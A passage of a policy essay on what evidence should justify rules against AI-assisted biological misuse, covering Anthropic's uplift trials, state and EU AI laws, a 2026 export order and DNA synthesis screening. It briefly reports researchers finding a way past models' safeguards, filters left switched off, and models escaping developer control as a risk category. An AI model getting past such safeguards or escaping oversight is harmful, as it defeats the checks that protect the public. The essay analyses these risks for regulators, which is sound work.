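Fouchier's precautions surely reduced the risk. But if we account for the chance that an argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues do, even a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby were right puts the yearly risk between one in a million and one in 100,000.

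Estimates that multiply many probabilities together are especially prone to error. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers that nuclear terrorists would have to overcome and pointed out that even odds at each would give them about one chance in a million. Grouping the same barriers into five, again with even odds at each, would give them one chance in 32. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, used his own model to estimate a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade. The specialists in Senator Lugar's 2005 survey also seem to have been far too pessimistic, so there is no simple rule for correcting such estimates. This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such probabilities are too unreliable for policy, at least when a decision depends on the exact figure.

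### Decisions that don't need an exact figure

A rough model can still help a regulator compare measures. Righetti estimates that biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk today, so checks on laboratory staff would address most of it. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth and science graduates account for 60%, so limits on what AI will teach graduates become more important. If every group's viruses are equally dangerous, which some of his reviewers doubted, these shares don't depend on how deadly an epidemic would be. But they would change substantially if biologists were only a tenth as willing as Righetti thinks, which is within his range. Biologists would then account for less than a quarter of the risk even today.

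Experts can also use the model to find out why they disagree. One might put the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 1%. A better trial could bring their estimates closer if they differ over how hard the laboratory work is, but not if they differ over how many people want to cause an epidemic.

A regulator could use the model to decide how small an increase a trial must be able to rule out. By Righetti's figures, each additional percentage point of science graduates who can make a virus adds about 780 deaths a year, if an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. A safeguard that halves the added risk but does harm equal to 500 deaths a year would break even once AI added 1,000 deaths a year, which takes an increase of about 1.3 points. The novice trial ruled out only increases above 6.9 points, so it would not justify dropping the safeguard, even if the trial's tasks were as hard as the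 real ones. But if graduates are a tenth as willing to attack as Righetti estimates, the break-even increase becomes 13 points and the same trial is reassuring.

The model can't serve as the trigger in a law. If a statute required safeguards whenever the yearly chance of an epidemic exceeded 1%, Righetti's estimate of 1.05% would make them compulsory, but his reviewers' estimate of 0.6% would not. No court could determine who was right, and a developer could escape the rule by hiring a more optimistic forecaster. A law should instead specify a test result that an auditor can check, such as a 10-point increase in a trial. The regulator can use the model to decide whether 10 points is the right number, and should publish the estimate of willingness it used.

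## Who must prove what under current AI rules

Even when a rule names a test result, someone must bear the burden of proof if the result is unclear. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI took on that burden themselves and released models with safeguards they could not show to be necessary. American state law is easier on developers. They must publish an assessment of the danger, but they can release a model even if officials find the assessment unconvincing.

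### Tests that could not clear Claude Opus 4

A model reaches Anthropic's capability threshold for biological and similar weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use them. Under the company's 2025 policy, a model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it reached this threshold or if the company had not established that it was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

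To clear a model, Anthropic uses tests that any seriously dangerous model should pass, so failing them is reassuring. To establish that a model is dangerous, it uses harder and more realistic tests, usually trials with people. A model can do too well on the easier tests to be cleared and too badly on the harder ones to be condemned. The results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, a long public report on its tests, were mixed in this way:

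| Test | Opus 4's result | Level set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Novices plan how to obtain a biological weapon | 2.53 times the score without AI | Up to 2.8 is acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk |
| First long virology task, done by the model alone | 83% | Below 50% clears the model, above 80% counts against it |
| Second long virology task | 72% | The same |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
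| Virology troubleshooting questions | Above the experts' average | The experts' average (22%) |

Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also spent three days playing the role of an attacker. They thought Opus 4 substantially raised the risk at some stages of obtaining a weapon, but still made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail.

The planning trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio of about 2.5 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but with so few people, the true ratio could easily have been higher. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points on each average without defining it. If that is the spread between individuals, which is the most favourable reading, the 95% interval for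 the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. Opus 4 would therefore have failed a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 2.8. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% and would have passed, because its interval on the same reading ends at about 2.5. (These intervals are new calculations that assume nine people per group.) Anthropic reached the same conclusions by judgement, calling the Opus 4 result too close to rule the danger out.

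The upper level of 5 was less useful because no model could have reached a fivefold uplift in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either.

OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as having High biological capability, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. A regulator required to prove that either model had crossed its threshold would have been unable to do so.

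Few developers had run a human uplift trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven leading developers, lists one only for Anthropic. A company that has never run a trial can truthfully say it has no trial evidence of uplift. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, because otherwise they have less to answer for if they test less.

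### Two uplift figures for one model

Anthropic has published two uplift figures for Opus 4, 2.53 and 1.82. Both are correct, because they come from different trials. The lower figure is from a virology trial in Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4.5:

| | Planning trial | Virology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices | Experts with doctorate-level knowledge |
| Task | A complete plan for obtaining a biological weapon | A written laboratory protocol for a difficult virus |
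| Whom the threshold concerns | People with basic technical training | State weapons programmes with moderate resources |
| Average score without AI | 25% | 27% (implied by the published ratio) |
| Average score with Opus 4 | 63% | 50% |
| Uplift | 2.53 | 1.82 |

In the virology trial, Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97, and about one more percentage point on the AI group's average score would have brought it to Anthropic's twofold warning level. Both groups had four days, instead of the two that Anthropic allowed for Opus 4, and the group without AI scored about 34%. Uplift is the ratio of the two groups' scores, so it has less room to grow as the group without AI improves. If people could score 50% without AI, even a model that helped everyone get a perfect score would have an uplift of only 2. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by giving everyone more time.

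Anthropic also set a threshold for critical failures, mistakes serious enough that a single one would probably make the protocol useless. An average below 4.5 out of 18 in the AI group would be an important signal, and people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from 2026, people using that model averaged 4.3, which is below the threshold if the two trials counted failures in the same way. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and in a separate trial of attack plans, no plan was judged both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. Anthropic therefore had good reasons not to treat 4.3 as decisive, though this may leave readers unsure what the threshold was for.

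### Arguments in place of fixed tests

Anthropic had already moved away from fixed levels by then, with the third version of its policy, announced in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions tied each level of capability to particular safeguards. The newer policy calls for a compelling argument that the risk is low, set out in published Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has rules for outside review of those reports.

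Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of what such an argument looks like. Its case that AI models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes consists of eight numbered claims, several of which rest on further claims. Unlike a single score, an argument like this can use everything the company knows. Opus 4's planning score alone, for example, would have cleared the model. But outsiders can check whether a ratio is above 2.8 much more easily than whether an argument is compelling, and the more claims an argument needs, the more likely one of them is wrong.

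In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel ones. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Earlier that year, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, he had accepted the company's verdict on that model but thought its process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

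His doubt is reasonable. Several correct "not yet" results are little evidence that a method would produce a "yes" once that became the correct result. But a government agency using the same tests would have the same problem, so this is an argument for better tests more than for changing who judges the results.

### Companies as judges of their own models

The precautionary decisions of 2025 introduced safeguards before any law required them, and they were fairly cheap. Anthropic's filters block a narrow class of weapons-related information and only moderately increase the cost of running the model.

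Filters also hinder scientists. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and most of the people stopped by even a very accurate filter will be honest. If one biology user in 100,000 means harm, a filter that stops 95% of those users and 0.5% of everyone else would stop nine or ten dangerous people and about 5,000 honest ones among a million users. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on whether the honest users lose an hour or a vaccine project. A company that judges its own filter has some reason to care about blocked scientists, because they are customers, but it doesn't suffer the harm caused by a late vaccine.

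A safeguard can also be documented but not running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. As a result, Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise.

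A company can also change its thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level of danger, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the promise. The August 2026 Risk Report also lists an update to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be improvements, because tests go out of date and a company that could never revise a threshold would be stuck with levels like the unreachable fivefold one. But the company that benefits from a looser threshold also decides whether to loosen it.

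Anthropic has given outsiders a somewhat larger role. The company says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, has had the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. That is better than letting managers choose alone, but the trust is still part of the company's governance.

Comparing companies is harder still. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count of twelve published safety policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. Many companies check their thresholds with private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed one. Anterola and colleagues also warn that a company with weak or unverifiable triggers pressures its competitors to adopt similar ones. Companies are therefore most likely to abandon voluntary caution when it starts to cost them sales.

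### What California, New York and the EU require

Three sets of rules now turn parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. They apply to the developers of the most powerful models:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Danger covered | Contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
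| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments for new models | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess and reduce the risks, and report to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | They can restrict or withdraw a model |

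SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", so its duties apply before any attack occurs. The harm must come from a single incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, so in effect it requires uplift. But it sets no maximum level of risk, and a developer may release a model when the evidence about it is inconclusive. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but not because the framework is weak.

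The law is also less useful for learning from near misses than its supporters hoped. Misuse counts as a reportable incident only if the catastrophic harm has occurred, so a developer that caught someone trying to plan an epidemic would not have to report the attempt as misuse. The cases Anthropic published in 2026 would probably not have qualified either.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition would have let a court decide that a developer had too little evidence of safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the prohibition and brought it close to SB 53. Under the final version, a new state office can examine what developers publish, but it can't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

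The EU goes further with a code of practice that is voluntary but is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, so an inconclusive result should count against release. The company makes the first judgement, but it also agrees to use independent evaluators unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

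The European Commission can then overrule that judgement. It can demand new safeguards if its own evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That standard of proof is well short of certainty, and it is closer to what a misuse regulator needs than anything in SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal or impose fines. But the EU doesn't license models in advance. Companies normally send their safety reports by the time a model goes on sale, which may be too late if anyone can download it.

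### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026, the United States government used a law written for exports to stop access to two AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

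The reported reason was the risk of cyberattacks, not biological misuse. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Users could then use the models for tasks such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

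Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the order on 30 June. In the meantime another developer had agreed to the government's request to release its new models first to a small group of partners, which delayed their general release without an order.

The government relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about products that pose an "unacceptable risk" of reaching foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown sees several problems. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law didn't cover it. The military intelligence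 rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to the whole world. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called this use of export law unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The order's speed was defensible. Waiting for a full trial could have been dangerous if a method of getting past the safeguards was already circulating, and the government reversed the restriction within 18 days. But the department published no standard for deciding when a risk is unacceptable, and no test that Anthropic could pass to have the restriction lifted. Outsiders could not judge whether the other company's report was accurate or whether rival models had the same weakness. An emergency power over biological misuse would need at least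 a written reason, even if only cleared experts could read it, and a date on which the order would expire unless officials justified it again.

### How much evidence should stop a model?

Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Until then he had mainly supported transparency rules. Amodei wrote that evidence from recent months had made the risks undeniable, above all the discovery that models like Mythos Preview threatened cybersecurity. That evidence showed a capability before a catastrophe, so it fits his case for acting early, but it was much less direct evidence about biological risks.

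The proposals that followed set very different standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would let the government block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to aircraft testing and notes that the evaluator in a rival proposal from OpenAI could not block a release. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let Washington block models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also override state AI laws.

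In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators would test the models and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

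The number of deaths in that standard is low, but the word "imminent" could make it very hard to meet. A developer could say that the virology model, which is 10% likely to be dangerous and would therefore add an expected 1,000 deaths a year, poses no imminent danger because nobody has a plot under way and the attack might come in ten years or never. Yet a model that was about to help someone poison 60 people would meet the standard. A regulator could argue that the danger becomes imminent when the model is released, but a statute shouldn't leave that question to a judge. A strict reading would again require something close to incident data for catastrophic misuse.

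Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it was under existing law. The June order partly supports that complaint, because the government had just stopped two models without showing that any attack was imminent. Anthropic said the draft reflected its June framework, but the change from "significant" to "imminent" was large. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company then promised to revise the bill.

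On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors, and a way for the government to pace the most advanced development. The plan would let the government block risky training as well as release, and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

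Blocking training needs a different kind of evidence from blocking release, because there is no finished model to test. Officials would have to make a forecast from the previous model's results, how fast abilities have been rising, and what the company's own evaluators have seen. Forecasts in this field have often been wrong. But a short wait needs less proof than a permanent ban. In the earlier example, the virology model would save 2,000 lives a year if harmless and cause a net loss of 8,000 if dangerous. If a three-month wait would show which is true, and only the first year of harm counts, the wait is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 6%. A permanent block with no further testing would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 20%.

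The proposal had a cool reception. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, presented it as another request by Amodei for the government to impose his own rules on every leading AI company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A leading company may well gain from rules that hold back its rivals. That doesn't show that the risk is small, but it is a reason for Congress to write the standard itself and for someone other than the developers to pay the evaluators, who might otherwise worry about being hired again.

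Mowshowitz criticised the plan from the other side, calling even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But he agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter rules and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both also think liability alone isn't enough. The injured party in a lawsuit normally has to prove what went wrong after the harm has occurred, and no AI company could compensate the victims of an epidemic that killed a million people.

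Lawfare quotes Amodei as also saying that the search for evidence must be honest enough that "it could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". By the same standard, an order blocking a model should state what result would lift it, such as a trial that rules out a doubling of novices' success.

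## Which biosecurity measures the evidence can justify

In the 1970s, biologists accepted restrictions on a new technology before it had harmed anyone. They then tested whether the danger was real, and most of the restrictions were relaxed in light of the evidence. Later controls on biology were based on other kinds of evidence, and governments have found some of these controls harder to adjust.

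### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some planned to put genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals into a kind of bacteria that can live in the human gut. Although nobody had fallen ill, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere in July 1974 to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that agreement into guidelines for its grant holders.

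At first the only evidence was expert judgement about a plausible mechanism. The precautions gave researchers time to collect more. Some experiments tried to produce the feared outcome in mice, and the results were reassuring. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the work that worried Berg's committee, so it was probably a false alarm. It did fairly little harm, because the general pause lasted months and the FDA approved insulin made by engineered bacteria as early as 1982.

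The Asilomar scientists were worried about accidents and left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Researchers can test whether an altered bacterium survives in the gut, but they can't rule out by experiment that someone will try to start an epidemic.

### Plague by post

US controls on dangerous pathogens began with a precursor event. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with links to white supremacists, misrepresented himself to a supplier and bought three vials of plague bacteria. The supplier became suspicious, and the police recovered the vials unopened. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud, and he received probation. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed a 2002 law that required laboratories to register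 the agents they held and the government to check the background of everyone with access.

One near miss was enough to justify the 1996 law because it revealed a specific gap that was cheap to close. The case for the 2002 law is weaker. Registration does little to stop someone like the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the letters. The controls also seem to have been expensive. A 2010 study led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the cost per paper of research on select agents rose two- to fivefold after the new laws. Some of that rise may reflect the large increase in biodefence funding after 2001, which would have raised the cost per paper under any rules.

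### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. Supporters said such work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared an accident or that someone would copy the results. In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous to people. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Only a handful of projects went through that review. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before it did, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within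 120 days.

The replacement took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible. An independent body reviews projects that might fall under the ban. The NIH director defended the policy by arguing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

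The policy includes something close to a standard of proof. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. This threshold is sensible, but the policy gives no number, so one reviewer might treat a 1% chance as trivial while another doesn't. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

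The penalties make the effects of this vagueness worse. A scientist who reports a harmless project may lose about three months to a review, while one who fails to recognise a dangerous project can lose federal funding for up to five years. Cautious scientists will avoid any project that might be judged dangerous, including some work that prepares for natural outbreaks, a concern shared by infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

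Twelve years of argument have produced little agreement about the size of this risk. In 2015, the estimates by Lipsitch and Inglesby and by Fouchier already differed by a factor of thousands, and the unresolved dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory has hardened both sides' positions. The government has still changed its rules four times, mostly in response to accidents, elections and missed deadlines, whereas relevant experiments led to the changes in Asilomar's rules.

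### Organisms that do not exist

Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and a group of 38 scientists writing in *Science* in December 2024 thought that doing so was at least a decade away. They warned that immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and that the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. They recommended against making one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build one.

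The warning against creating mirror bacteria rested on theory, supported by experiments on mirror-image molecules. Courts in the earlier cases all had more evidence than this, and some biologists doubt that such a bacterium could find enough food to spread. But the warning is more credible than most, because several of the scientists who issued it were arguing against their own work towards mirror cells, and because following it would disrupt almost nothing. No patient, company or laboratory depends on mirror bacteria, and the scientists did not object to research on the mirror-image molecules that may be useful as drugs. The July 2026 policy adopted part of their advice by classing the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that can't receive federal money.

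The ban would be harder to justify in 20 years if an industry had grown up around the technology. Regulators also could not write it as a list of known organisms, which is how select agent rules work. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Tucholski, 2026) makes a similar point about cells built from scratch and favours rules based on what an organism can do and where people will use it.

### What DNA screening checks

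Laboratories order synthetic DNA online, and some own benchtop machines that make it. Before shipping an order, a supplier can screen both the order and the customer. Order screening compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence. If a sequence matches, an expert usually reviews it and may question the customer, refuse the order or call the authorities.

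Dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with their relatives, so a crude comparison would raise constant false alarms. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework therefore excluded any match if the identical sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism.

The evidence for screening came mostly from demonstrations. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from a live virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Companies had begun screening voluntarily by then, partly to get sensible rules in place before anything went wrong. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper system without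 human review, but they withdrew it within months, after critics objected that it would miss more.

In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some screening software failed to flag. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they spent months helping the software's makers correct the weakness, after which the programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The study is evidence that screening based on a fixed list will become less effective as AI improves, and that suppliers can fix it quickly when testing exposes a weakness. Google DeepMind has since developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins, described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, which could help suppliers recognise where a sequence came from, but only if the tool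 that designed it uses the watermark.

### Is screening worth its cost?

Suppose that screening every order in the United States cost $100 million a year. That is probably too high, since free software exists and most large suppliers already screen. If the government values a life at $10 million, screening would have to prevent 10 deaths a year to justify its cost. Righetti's estimates imply about 3,750 expected deaths a year from deliberately caused epidemics, even without better AI, so preventing one such epidemic in 375 would be enough. If Righetti has overestimated the risk a hundredfold, screening would have to prevent about 27% of these epidemics.

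Delays to research could easily matter more than the financial cost of screening. If false alarms held up enough medical work to cause another 100 deaths a year, screening would need to prevent about 3% of epidemics to be worthwhile on Righetti's figures. On the hundredfold lower figures, it would not be worthwhile even if it prevented every epidemic. Approving known laboratories quickly is therefore worth more than making the software cheaper.

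The weak point in the calculation is the estimate of how many epidemics screening would prevent. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If those targets were met, a dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 72% chance of being caught. But an attacker would look for a lax supplier, so the group also wants suppliers and governments to avoid revealing which companies are lax.

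American rules can affect some foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put the US share of global synthetic DNA purchases at 30% to 40%. Foreign companies that want those customers would have to comply too, so Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could plausibly cover about half of global orders.

### From funding conditions to law

On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's executive order, the White House issued a new screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The standards agency NIST will test the screening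 software. The main weakness of the 2024 framework was that it relied on companies' own assurances. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It doesn't cover laboratories without federal money, which do an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A would-be attacker is also unlikely to have a federal grant. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do the work.

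Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to screen orders and customers, and auditors would test them at random intervals by posing as suspicious buyers. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem. Courts could order violators to stop, and could fine individuals up to $500,000 and companies up to $750,000.

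The bill handles error unusually well. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and products that are "clearly non-hazardous" could be exempt from customer checks, so buyers would bear the burden of proof only when a sequence is dangerous or doubtful. The department would have to review the rules at least every two years. The random tests would also measure how much screening catches, the number missing from the cost calculation.

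Industry support has been strong. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the bill, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Cotton's office. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, which FAI announced in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have interests of their own. AI companies may prefer rules that fall on somebody else's product, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that large DNA suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But companies that already screen are right that they lose business to competitors that don't.

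Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, reached a House committee at the end of August. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine them. A lighter alternative, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would support voluntary standards "without regulation". Better standards would help, but the suppliers that most need them are the least likely to adopt them voluntarily.

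The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a broader biotechnology act. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, and national governments would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The maximum penalty would be 5% of a company's annual global revenue. For a company with revenue of $300 million, that would be $15 million, 20 times the maximum under S. 3741. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification.

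### Matching measures to evidence

Screening is one of several measures a regulator could choose, and each calls for different evidence:

| Measure | Cost | Reversibility | Evidence that would suffice | Evidence that should end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing duties | Low: staff time and the price of trials | High | A plausible way for the product to help an attacker | Repeated results that could no longer change any decision |
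| Customer and order screening | Low if known laboratories get fast approval | High | A credible route to harm, and tests in which suppliers miss dangerous orders | Tests showing that it stops almost nothing, or a cheaper control that works as well |
| Verified access to advanced biological AI | Moderate: some scientists wait or lose access | Fairly high, but abandoned projects may not resume | Tests that cannot rule out a doubling of novices' success, or substantial help to experts | A trial that rules out such help, or equal help freely available elsewhere |
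| Limits on open release | High for independent researchers | High for the limit, none for a release | The same tests, if safeguards would not survive a download | The same results, or an equally capable model that anyone can already download |
| Bans | Very high if people rely on the product, near zero if nobody does | Low once teams and companies have left | Strong evidence of severe danger, and of why milder measures would fail | Independent evidence of safety, or a safeguard that works; otherwise an expiry date |

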